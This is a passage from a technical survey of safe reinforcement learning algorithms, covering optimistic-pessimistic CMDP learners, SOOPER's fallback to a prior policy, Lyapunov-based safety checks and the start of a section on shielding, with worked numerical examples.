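The OptCMDP algorithm is optimistic about both reward and cost, so its candidate policies include the best safe policy but also unsafe ones. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about cost.

1. Average the observed rewards and costs and estimate the transition probabilities, as OptCMDP does. For an action that the learner has tried $n$ times in a given state and at a given step, the basic uncertainty is $\beta=\sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z=\log(16S^2AHK/\delta)$.
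2. Raise each cost estimate by $(1+HS)\beta$. The first part covers the error in the cost and the second covers errors in the transition probabilities.
3. Raise each reward estimate by a larger multiple of $\beta$.
4. Compute the expected cost of $\pi_0$ from the raised costs. If it is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$, which is halfway between the policy's true cost and the threshold, play $\pi_0$ in this episode.
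5. Otherwise, take all policies whose expected cost is at most $\tau$ according to the raised costs. Use a linear program to find the one with the highest expected reward according to the raised rewards, and play it.

Step 4 is needed, even though the designers already know that $\pi_0$ is safe, because step 5 tests every policy using the raised costs. Early in learning, these costs can put all policies above the threshold, including $\pi_0$, and the linear program would then have no solution. Once the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ has fallen below the halfway point, $\pi_0$ passes the test with enough room that policies close to it pass too.

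The wait can be very long. Suppose the van plans ten million trips with $\delta=0.05$ and a limit of 0.01, and its safe policy is the slow road, with a known cost of 0. The van never takes the fast road until the raised cost of the slow road, $2\sqrt{22.6/n}$ after $n$ trips, falls below 0.005, which takes about 3.6 million trips. The first policy it tries afterwards takes the fast road only about once in 1,900 trips, because OptPess-LP does not cap the raised cost at 1, and for a road with no data it is about 9.5 crashes per trip.

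Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner plays meets the limit, and that the regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\xi}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\xi,\xi^2\}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term comes mainly from the episodes in which the learner plays $\pi_0$. In the small problem with five states, two actions and ten steps, if the constants are 1 and the margin is 1, the learner may need 2.5 million such episodes. With a margin of 0.1, it may need 250 million.

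If the designers know $\pi_0$ but not its cost, the learner can estimate the cost by playing $\pi_0$ for a while. Later algorithms also have bounds that depend less on the size of the problem. In a comparison by Kitamura and colleagues, the best bound for problems of this kind still contains $1/\xi$, but its leading term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$, about 7 here.

### Why a small margin slows learning

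The usual proof of low regret for an optimistic learner assumes that the best safe policy $\pi^*$ is among the candidates. Pessimistic cost estimates can exclude $\pi^*$, because its true cost is often close to the threshold and even a small overestimate can then put it above.

The proof for OptPess-LP gets around this with a mixture that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and $\pi_0$ otherwise. Suppose the raised costs put $\pi^*$ above the threshold by an error $e$. In step 5 they put $\pi_0$ below it by at least $\xi/2$. The mixture passes the safety test if $\gamma e\le(1-\gamma)\,\xi/2$, so the largest share that is sure to pass is

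$$\gamma=\frac{\xi}{\xi+2e}.$$

| Error in the cost of $\pi^*$ | Share of $\pi^*$, margin 1 | Share of $\pi^*$, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

If the margin is a tenth as large, the learner must cut its error to a tenth to reach the same share. Errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so this takes a hundred times as much data.

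The learner plays whichever passing policy has the highest optimistic reward, rather than computing or playing this mixture. That policy might avoid the states that $\pi^*$ visits, and the error $e$ would then never shrink. The large bonus in step 3 prevents this. The mixture loses at most a share $2e/\xi$ of the reward difference between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_0$, which is at most $H$. The bonus includes an extra $4H(1+SH)\beta/\xi$ per step, which is enough to offset this loss. The mixture's optimistic reward is then at least the true reward of $\pi^*$, and so is that of the policy the learner plays.

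The regret in each episode is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimates its own policy's reward. These overestimates shrink as the learner collects data, and their sum is of order $\sqrt K/\xi$, where the factor $1/\xi$ comes from the bonus.

In the small problem with a margin of 1, the whole bonus is $2{,}091\beta$, which exceeds the largest possible reward for a step until the learner has tried the action more than 100 million times. In most realistic runs, OptPess-LP would therefore choose among safe policies almost entirely by the information they provide.

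### Problems with too many states to list

OptPess-LP keeps separate estimates for every state, and its linear program grows with the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues extend safety in every episode to linear CMDPs, where the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of each state and action, as rewards are in a linear bandit. Their analysis assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only the transitions.

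They first study a bandit version, in which the learner plays the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about that policy's cost is more than $\xi/2$. Each time, it collects data in exactly the directions of the feature space where that cost is uncertain. The uncertainty can be large only a limited number of times in $d$ dimensions, so the learner plays the safe policy on the order of $\ln K$ times. If it played the safe policy in a fixed share of all rounds, its regret would grow linearly.

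For CMDPs, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm OPSE-LCMDP applies a similar rule indirectly. It chooses actions at random, favoring those with a higher sum of optimistic reward and $\lambda$ times pessimistic safety. A larger $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm checks whether the policy with the largest allowed $\lambda$ passes the pessimistic safety test. If that policy fails, the algorithm plays the safe policy instead. Otherwise it uses bisection to find a small $\lambda$ that still passes. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the algorithm plays the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain, which happens at most on the order of $d^3H^4\xi^{-2}\ln(KH/\delta)$ times.

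With high probability, every policy meets the limit, and the regret is of order $\xi^{-1}\sqrt{d^5H^8K}$ plus a term proportional to $\xi^{-2}$. The computing time does not depend on the number of states. The best earlier method for linear CMDPs allowed violations of order $\sqrt K$ and took computing time of order $K^H$, which is $10^{40}$ for 10,000 episodes of ten steps.

With five features, ten steps, a margin of 1 and constants of 1, the leading term of the regret bound is about $559{,}000\sqrt K$. Total regret cannot exceed $10K$, so the bound is still informative only after about three billion episodes.

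### What no safe learner can avoid

Some of the extra regret from a small margin $\xi$ is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues proved for bandits that any learner that is safe in every round has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{AK}$ or $\xi^{-2}$, whichever is larger. With a margin of 0.01, $\xi^{-2}$ is 10,000. The known safe algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt K/\xi$. Kitamura and colleagues compare their result with the lower bound and leave open whether the factor $1/\xi$ can be removed.

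Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a lower bound that seems to answer the question. They distinguish the margin $\xi$ of the policy that the designers supply from $\rho$, the largest margin of any policy, and show that a safe learner can have a regret of order at least

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{\xi\rho}.$$

The $\sqrt K/\rho$ term comes from a high-reward action whose expected cost is so close to the threshold that the learner can't tell whether it is over. Suppose a harm with a cost of 1 may occur in each episode, the threshold is 0.5, and the high-reward action has an expected cost of either 0.5 or 0.505. Even after 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.005, so the learner can't reliably tell the two cases apart. To be safe in both, it must sometimes choose a less rewarding action with a lower cost.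 If that action has an expected cost of 0, the learner must choose it about 100 times in 10,000 episodes. If its expected cost is 0.45, the margin is only 0.05 and the learner must choose it about 900 times. All of these choices are unnecessary if the high-reward action's expected cost is 0.5.

Zuo and Stradi state the result for rewards that can change from episode to episode, but this argument also works for fixed rewards. The factor $1/\xi$ therefore seems impossible to remove when the supplied policy already has the largest possible margin.

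The $1/(\xi\rho)$ term arises because the learner can explore in only a small fraction of episodes. If two promising actions, one safe and one unsafe, have costs that differ from the threshold by around $\rho=0.1$, telling them apart takes roughly $1/\rho^2=100$ observations. If the supplied policy has a margin of $\xi=0.01$, the learner can try these actions in only about $\xi/\rho$ of the episodes, or one in ten. It therefore needs about 1,000 episodes and uses the supplied policy in most of them.

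### Rewards that change between episodes

The guarantees for OptPess-LP and OPSE-LCMDP assume that expected rewards stay the same across episodes. In the adversarial setting, rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, as prices might, while expected costs and transition probabilities stay fixed. Stradi and colleagues give the first algorithm for this setting that satisfies the cost constraints in every episode.

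Their algorithm, S-OPS, first chooses a policy as an optimistic learner would, so this policy may be unsafe. It then computes an upper limit $w$ on the policy's expected cost. If $w$ is above the threshold, it tosses a weighted coin before the episode and plays the known safe policy instead with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}.$$

With this probability, the expected cost of the coin toss is at most $\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)w=\tau$. On its first trip, the van must allow for a cost of 1 on the fast road, so it takes the slow road with probability 0.99. This probability falls to 0.8 once the data show that the fast road's cost is at most 0.05, and to 0.5, which is the best safe policy, once they show that the cost is at most 0.02.

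S-OPS can explore from the first trip because it uses the known cost $c_0$ directly, whereas OptPess-LP waits until its own data confirm that $\pi_0$ is safe. However, S-OPS is again safe only on average over the coin toss. When the coin selects the untested road, the van's trip could be far more dangerous than the limit allows.

When the margin is below 1, the original regret bound grows as $\sqrt K/\xi^2$. Zuo and Stradi improve this to $\sqrt K/\xi$ for the same algorithm. The earlier proof counted the full cost uncertainty of the optimistic policy in each episode, even though S-OPS rarely plays that policy when its cost is uncertain. The new proof weights the uncertainty by the probability that S-OPS plays the policy.

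The paper's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer policy than the one supplied. It finds the policy with the largest margin according to optimistic estimates and computes a lower limit on that policy's true margin. To collect data, it mixes this policy with the supplied one by the same coin-toss rule. It stops when the lower limit is at least half the optimistic estimate. The new policy then has a margin of at least $\rho/2$, and S-OPS uses it as the safe policy for the remaining episodes. If the supplied policy's margin passes this test, MA-OPS keeps that policy.

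With high probability, MA-OPS meets the limit in every episode, including during the search, and its regret is of order $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(\xi\rho)$. This matches the lower bound in $K$, $\xi$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose the supplied policy has a margin of $\xi=0.01$ and another policy has a margin of $\rho=0.5$. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, $\sqrt K/\xi$ is 100,000, while the expression for MA-OPS is 2,200. The search doesn't help the van, because no policy is safer than the slow road.

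If the designers know only that some strictly safe policy exists, the learner can still find one, but it may break the limit while it searches. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for this case, CV-OPS, finishes the search within a number of episodes that grows as $1/\rho^4$ but does not depend on $K$. For $\rho=0.1$, this bound is 10,000 times a constant that depends on the size of the problem.

### SOOPER and the use of a conservative fallback

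A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and its designers rarely know a set of features that makes its behaviour linear. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, handles such systems with a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It starts from a set of known safe policies. In the first stage, it ignores reward and runs the policies in the set whose outcomes are most uncertain. It adds similar policies to the set when the pessimistic cost of a known safe policy, plus an allowance for the difference between that policy and the new one, is within the limit. It optimises reward only in the second stage. The final policy is near-optimal, but performance during the first stage can be arbitrarily bad.

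Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine the two stages in an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative prior policy, which the designers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and can switch to this policy in the middle of an episode. Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, it checks whether

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<\tau.$$

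The sum is the cost so far, with later costs discounted by $\gamma$. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If the condition fails, the prior policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. It can take a proposed action with a discounted pessimistic future cost of 5, but not one with a future cost of 7. As with the budget in conservative bandits, a robot that incurs little cost early in the episode can take more risks later.

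SOOPER trains its policies on episodes simulated with its own model. A simulated episode ends whenever the real robot would have to fall back on the prior policy, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would collect from there. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid the fallback when it can get more reward without it. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages it to gather data that will allow a wider choice of policies later. The planning problem has no separate cost constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning method can solve it.

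Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the expected-cost limit in every episode. Their bound on cumulative regret is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the system. It is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. The proof requires that:

- the prior policy meets the cost limit under every model of the system that the designers consider plausible at the start;
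- the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, at rates with known limits;
- the dynamics belong to a class of functions for which a known kernel describes how similar the outcomes of different states and actions are, and the designers know a limit on their complexity;
- the random disturbances are independent and normally distributed;
- the model's uncertainty estimates contain the true dynamics with high probability.

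In practice, SOOPER uses a group of neural networks as its model and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments, but the networks could all make the same wrong prediction in a situation the data do not cover, in which case the theorem would not apply.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, which included tasks from the RWRL and SafetyGym benchmarks and a model of a race car. Each prior policy was trained on altered dynamics, and the learner then continued on the true ones. SOOPER's reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any competing algorithm that stayed within the limit on the same task. It also met the limit when it controlled a pole on a cart from small greyscale images and when it started from a policy trained on two million recorded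 transitions.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in both its controls and its position measurements. Its prior policy came from a physics simulator. SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

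This is good evidence that the fallback can work on a real machine, although Wendl and colleagues ran the hardware experiment only five times and report average costs. Even if one in three training runs broke the limit, all five would stay within it 13% of the time. The method also requires someone to return the car to the start after every attempt, and Wendl and colleagues call learning without such resets an open problem.

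## Lyapunov functions as a step-by-step safety check

Before each action, SOOPER decides whether the robot can still meet its cost limit, which requires estimating the cost of everything that might follow. Control engineers have a general tool, the Lyapunov function, for turning a long-run requirement into a test of a single step. It assigns a number to every state of a system. If this number keeps falling by enough until the system reaches a goal, the system must eventually settle there. For example, a ball rolling across a flat floor constantly loses energy to friction, so we don't need to calculate its path to know that it will stop.

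Reinforcement learning researchers use Lyapunov functions for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to ensure stability, meaning that the system returns to its goal after a disturbance. The other is to keep the expected total cost in a CMDP (a Markov decision process with a separate cost signal) below its threshold. The proofs look alike, but neither guarantee implies the other, because a stable system can do a lot of damage on its way to the goal and a policy can stay within a cost limit without settling at a goal.

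### The region of attraction

Suppose a motor has to keep a pole upright. Let $x_t$ be how far the pole leans at step $t$, and let the next lean be

$$x_{t+1}=1.5\,x_t+u_t,$$

where the motor's push $u_t$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Without the motor, any lean grows by half at every step. A simple controller pushes back by the amount of the lean, or by 1 if the lean is larger than that. From a lean of up to 1, the next lean is half as large. From a larger lean $x$, the next one is $1.5x-1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is below 2. The size of the lean, $v(x)=|x|$, therefore falls at every step from any starting lean below 2. At exactly 2 the pole stays where it is, and beyond 2 it falls over.

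The leans below 2 are the controller's region of attraction. A system that starts in this region never leaves it and converges to the goal. The region depends on the policy as well as the machine. For example, if the controller used only half of the motor's strength, the pole would recover only from leans below 1.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety as staying inside this region. Their example is a self-driving car that can always get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. They find the region using a standard theorem: if the dynamics are continuous and $v$ falls from every state with $v(x)\le c$ except the goal, then all the states in this set belong to the region of attraction. The designers therefore need to check only the next step instead of all future steps, but they have to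 check it for every state in the set.

### Choosing among controllers that all descend

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the safety condition into the actions the agent can choose. The designers supply several controllers that all lower the same Lyapunov function $L$, and the agent learns when to use each one. Suppose that outside the goal region $L$ is positive and every available action either reaches the region or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. The agent then reaches the region from a state $s$ within $L(s)/\Delta$ steps, rounded up, because otherwise $L$ would fall to zero or below outside the region. On the way, $L$ never rises above its starting value, so the agent cannot stray far from the goal. These guarantees hold for any learning algorithm, and even for an agent that switches controllers at random.

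When disturbances are random, guaranteeing that $L$ falls at every step is often unrealistic. Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result for cases where $L$ has an upper limit and each step has some minimum probability of lowering it by $\Delta$. Suppose the limit is 10, $\Delta$ is 1, and each step lowers $L$ by 1 with probability $p$. Ten such steps in a row are enough to reach the goal from anywhere. 100 steps give the agent ten separate chances to do this, so the probability that it has not arrived by then is at most $(1-p^{10})^{10}$. This bound is 1.4% for $p=0.9$ but 99% for $p=0.5$, where it takes about 47,000 steps to fall to 1%. The agent still arrives eventually with probability 1, but without a fixed deadline, and $L$ may rise in the meantime.

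Perkins and Barto tried the method on four simulated control problems and reported reasonable performance from the start of learning. They also acknowledged that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find and that the restriction can rule out better but still safe ways of reaching the goal. The method is mainly for tasks such as bringing a system to a target, keeping it there, or following a path.

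### Enlarging a certified region with data

In Perkins and Barto's method, designers must know enough about the system to be sure that every controller lowers $L$. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume only a rough model of the dynamics and a statistical estimate of its errors, which improves as data come in.

For every state on a fine grid, their method predicts the next state and computes an upper limit on the value of $v$ there. The controller passes if this upper limit is below the present value by a further margin, which covers the states between the grid points. If every state is within a distance $w$ of a grid point, the margin is $Kw$ with

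$$K=L_v L_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v,$$

where $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to the next. The certified region is the largest set $\{v(x)\le c\}$ in which all grid points pass.

For the pole, these three constants are 1, 1.5 and 1, so $K$ is 4. With $w=0.01$, the margin is 0.04. Suppose the model's predictions are correct, but the learner can be sure of them only to within an error $e$. A lean $x$ between 1 and 2 falls by $1-0.5x$ in one step, so it passes if $x<2-2e-0.08$. With an error of 0.3, the certified region extends to 1.32. If more data reduce the error to 0.1, the region extends to 1.72, and at 0.01 it reaches 1.90, close to the true limit of 2. Very small leans fail the test because $v$ can hardly fall any further. For these states, the method relies on a controller that the designers already know to be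 stable near the goal. In this example, that controller must work for leans of up to about 0.7.

The learner then repeatedly chooses the policy with the largest certified region, tries the most informative actions that are sure to keep the system inside that region, and updates its model. An exploratory action need not lower $v$, since the certified policy can bring the system back from any state in the region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true one. In an illustrative run, the region grew from a small area around the goal to the largest safe set after 30 measurements. In a simulated pendulum task, the method improved a neural network policy without the pendulum ever falling.

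The proof requires that:

- the dynamics and the policies are Lipschitz continuous, with known limits on how fast they change;
- the model is well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error bars contain the true dynamics for all states, all actions and any amount of data;
- the designers have an initial controller that is stable in some small region;
- they also have a suitable Lyapunov function for the whole state space;
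- the system itself is deterministic, although measurements of it may be noisy.

The energy of a mechanical system is a good candidate for its Lyapunov function. Another candidate is the policy's total future penalty $v(x)$ from state $x$, if every state except the goal has a positive penalty. Without discounting, this total falls at each step before the goal, because the penalty just incurred is no longer part of it. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total falls only if the present penalty exceeds $(1-\gamma)v(x)$.

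The method takes a lot of computation because of the grid. For one variable between $-2$ and $2$, keeping every value within 0.01 of a grid point takes about 200 points. A cart with a pole has four variables, and an even grid of the same accuracy would need about 400 billion points.

A stability certificate covers only what the designers put into the goal and the Lyapunov function. For example, a car that always returns to the middle of its lane is stable even if a pedestrian is standing there.

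### From stability to total cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function to enforce a cost limit instead. They start from a baseline policy $\pi_b$, which here means a policy whose expected cost is within the threshold $\tau$. (Its reward may be poor.) The function $L$ is never negative, is zero when the episode ends, and is at most $\tau$ in the starting state $s_1$. A new policy $\pi$ is acceptable if it satisfies the one-step inequality

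$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,L(s')\Big]\;\le\;L(s)$$

in every state $s$. Here $L(s)$ works as a budget for the rest of the episode. The expected cost of the present step, plus the expected budget afterwards, must not exceed the present budget.

To see why this enforces the total limit, write the inequality as a bound on the expected cost of step $t$, which is at most $L(s_t)$ minus the expected value of $L(s_{t+1})$. Adding this up over an episode of $T$ steps gives

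$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L(s_t)-L(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]=L(s_1)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_{T+1})]=L(s_1)\le\tau .$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, and the final term is zero because the episode is over. The episode length $T$ can be random, but Chow and colleagues assume it has a fixed upper limit.

The agent can check the inequality one state at a time, but the inequality doesn't limit the cost of each step, as a step-wise constraint would. The budget has to balance only on average, so it can rise after a bad outcome. For example, in a state with a budget of 0.5, a policy may take an action that has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a cost of 10 and otherwise leads to no cost, because the expected cost is 0.5. In the bad case, the budget rises to 10, and the check then allows the agent to incur that cost.

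### How much a new policy may change

If $L$ were simply the baseline's expected future cost, the new policy could not increase the expected cost from any state. To make room for improvement, Chow and colleagues add an allowance $\epsilon(s)\ge 0$ to the cost of each state:

$$L(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\epsilon(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big].$$

The baseline then satisfies the one-step inequality with exactly $\epsilon(s)$ to spare. A new policy may therefore exceed the baseline by up to $\epsilon(s)$ in state $s$, counting the cost of the step and the change in the remaining budget together.

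The total allowance must fit within the gap between the baseline's cost and the threshold. If the baseline visits state $s$ an expected $N(s)$ times per episode, Chow and colleagues set the allowance with the linear program

$$\max_{\epsilon\ge 0}\;\sum_s\epsilon(s)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_s N(s)\,\epsilon(s)\le\tau-V_c^{\pi_b}(s_1).$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline's expected cost is 0.2, and an episode lasts ten steps on average. If the allowance is the same in every state, the paper's solution is the threshold minus the baseline's expected cost, divided by the expected episode length, which is $(0.5-0.2)/10=0.03$. The starting budget is then $0.2+10\times0.03=0.5$, which equals the threshold.

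Suppose that in some state the expected cost plus remaining budget is 0.2 for the baseline's route and 0.8 for a shortcut. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability $x$ has an expected total of $0.2+0.6x$. This total must not exceed 0.23, so the new policy can take the shortcut at most 5% of the time.

If the allowances don't have to be equal, the program gives the entire allowance to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline is expected to visit that state 0.01 times per episode, the state's allowance is 30 and all the others are zero. The limit still holds, but the new policy gets almost no freedom in the states it usually visits. If the baseline never reaches some state, the program has no finite solution. Chow and colleagues use a constant allowance in their deep learning algorithms, which is probably more sensible.

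They also prove that, with a different allowance, the set of acceptable policies contains the best safe policy, provided the baseline is already close to it. In the example, if every episode lasts exactly ten steps and a step can cost at most 1, the two policies may differ in no more than 0.15% of their choices in any state. Chow and colleagues note that this condition is hard to check because the best safe policy is unknown.

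### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration, for a CMDP with known transition probabilities, repeats these steps:

1. Compute the current policy's expected cost from every state.
2. Find the allowance with the linear program and compute $L$.
3. Compute the current policy's expected reward from every state.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the one-step inequality.
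5. Use the resulting policy as the new baseline.

If the first policy is within the threshold, so is every later one, and the reward never falls. The policies also converge if small extra terms are added to give each optimisation problem a unique solution. Safe value iteration updates its reward estimates by one step instead of fully evaluating each policy's reward, then chooses the best acceptable action probabilities and recomputes $L$. It has the same safety guarantee and also converges, but Chow and colleagues don't prove that its reward improves with every iteration.

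Neither algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best safe policy. Suppose a van has to cross two roads, with a cost threshold of 0.1 for the whole trip. A risky crossing adds 0.1 to the expected cost on either road, and earns a reward of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Starting from a baseline that takes no risks, a constant allowance gives 0.05 to each road. The van then takes each risky crossing half of the time, for an expected reward of 1.5. Its expected cost is now 0.1, so the next allowance is zero. Taking no risk on the first road and always taking it on the second would earn a reward of 2 at the same expected cost. But the algorithm stops at 1.5, because the one-step inequality no longer allows the cost on the second road to increase.

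### The grid experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on a $25\times25$ grid. The agent moves towards a destination but slips to a random neighbouring square on 5% of its moves. Every move uses fuel, and reaching the destination earns a reward of 1,000. Each step on an obstacle has a safety cost of 1, with a threshold of 5 per episode. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the grid and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. For the planning comparison, they gave the algorithms the transition probabilities, varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%, and averaged the results over 20 trials.

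Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the limit, but numerical problems reduced its reward as obstacles became more common. A Lagrangian method, which penalizes the cost, usually earned close to the best reward but broke the limit on the denser grids.

Two older methods that replace the total limit with stricter conditions were safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. One divides the total limit by the maximum episode length, which leaves $5/200=0.025$ per step. An agent under this per-step limit can almost never deliberately step on an obstacle, although the actual constraint permits five such steps.

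On a larger $60\times60$ grid, each round of policy optimisation took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration took 60 rounds, or about 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration took about 200 rounds, or 5,000 seconds. Solving the full linear program for the CMDP took more than 9,500 seconds, but it found the best safe policy.

In a second set of experiments, the agent used neural networks and did not know the transition probabilities. Its input was either its position or an image of the map, and the threshold was 1 or 5. Chow and colleagues report that once their algorithms found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe, while the Lagrangian method was more likely to exceed the threshold. But the researchers started from a randomised policy to make the task harder, so the algorithms lacked the safe baseline that the theorem assumes. The results are therefore evidence that the method can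 recover from an unsafe start, but they do not show that it avoids violations from the first episode.

### Continuous control

A robot's state can take infinitely many values, and so can its actions, such as speed and steering. The one-step inequality therefore has to hold in infinitely many states, and checking it in each state means averaging over infinitely many actions. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) gives two approximate ways to enforce it.

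The first, $\theta$-projection, restricts each change to the policy network's parameters. The second, $a$-projection, adds a safety layer after the network. The network proposes an action $a_\theta$, and the layer changes it as little as possible to satisfy

$$g^\top(a-a_b)\le\epsilon ,$$

where $a_b$ is the baseline's action and $g$ estimates how quickly the expected future cost rises as the action moves away from it. If the proposal fails the test, the layer uses

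$$a=a_\theta-\frac{g^\top(a_\theta-a_b)-\epsilon}{g^\top g}\,g .$$

The paper has a plus sign before the correction, which would move the action in the wrong direction. These algorithms discount later costs by $\gamma$, and the constant allowance is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the threshold and the baseline's cost. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the earlier figures, the allowance is again 0.03. If the baseline drives at a speed of 1, the network proposes 3, and the estimated cost rises by 0.02 per unit of speed, the layer reduces the speed to 2.5.

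Chow and colleagues tested both versions in a physics simulator, each with two standard learning methods, DDPG and PPO.

| Task | What has a cost of 1 | Steps per episode | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | A step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | A step outside a safe strip | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Picking up a bomb | 15 | 4 | 2 |
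| Ant-Gather | Picking up a bomb | Up to 500 | 10 | 5 |

Over ten runs per setting, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while with the Lagrangian method the cost tended to move back and forth across it. The safety layer often learned faster and had fewer violations than $\theta$-projection. On Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned a much higher reward but exceeded the limit more often.

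These limits are fairly loose. The simulated cheetah is allowed to exceed its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. Ant-Gather starts with eight bombs, so no agent could break the limit of 10 unless bombs reappear. Chow and colleagues also chose each algorithm's settings by trying many combinations and reporting the best, and on a real machine those trial runs could do damage too.

In the harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal five to ten metres away without hitting obstacles at speed. The Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the others, but every algorithm ended with an average cost above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict limit. They then put one trained policy on a real robot in an office, where it travelled 500 metres over five repetitions of 12 tasks. It avoided people and furniture, and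 stopped several times when it found no clear path. The trial shows that the policy worked outside the simulator, but it did not test safe learning on a real robot because the robot did not learn during the trial.

### Where function approximation breaks the proof

The proof of the total limit requires the one-step inequality to hold for the true costs and transitions in every state the new policy can reach. If the inequality fails by up to $e$ per step, the expected total can exceed the threshold by $e$ times the expected length of the episode. In the example with ten steps, an error of 0.03 per step is as large as the entire allowance and could raise the total cost from 0.5 to 0.8. The deep learning versions introduce such errors in four places.

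- A neural network estimates the future cost from a limited amount of data. The algorithms use this estimate without adding a margin for its error, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues' stability test includes one.
- The safety layer treats the cost as a straight line around the baseline's action. If the true extra cost of raising the speed by $z$ is $0.02z+0.01z^2$, the increase of 1.5 in the earlier example costs 0.0525, not 0.03.
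- $\theta$-projection replaces the inequality in every state with an average over sampled states. A large excess in one state can then disappear behind savings in others. The samples also come from the old policy, and the new one may visit the bad state more often.
- The 2018 algorithms first compute acceptable action probabilities for a sample of states, then train a policy network to imitate them. The network may behave differently in other states.

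In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues acknowledge that an update can produce an unsafe policy and that the algorithm cannot automatically recover. They suggest reducing only the cost until the policy is safe again, though this remedy takes effect only after an unsafe update. They also suggest aiming for a lower threshold from the start, which works if the threshold is lowered by more than the total error, but they give no bound on this error.

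### Missing regret bounds

A common objection to these methods is that they lack a regret analysis. The 2018 guarantees apply to a known CMDP, so they do not cover how much data a learner needs, how it should explore, or how much reward it loses while it learns. A learner that always followed its baseline policy would satisfy every safety condition but earn no more than the baseline.

Later work fills this gap with other methods. OptPess-LP and an algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues both combine a regret bound with safety in every episode, but neither covers neural networks.

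SOOPER also has both guarantees and comes closest to an answer for continuous control. Its pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's future cost serves much the same purpose as $L$. Unlike the network estimates in the 2019 algorithms, this estimate includes a margin for model errors, but the guarantees hold only if that margin is large enough.

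## Shields that block every action known to be unsafe

Lyapunov methods for cost limits and SOOPER both bound an expected cost, so they permit a dangerous action if it causes accidents rarely enough. A shield, which sits between the learner and the environment, is stricter. It blocks an action if any outcome possible under its model could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that outcome is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from a 2015 method for enforcing rules on running systems. Its method computes the shield before learning starts, using a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment.

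### Writing down what must never happen

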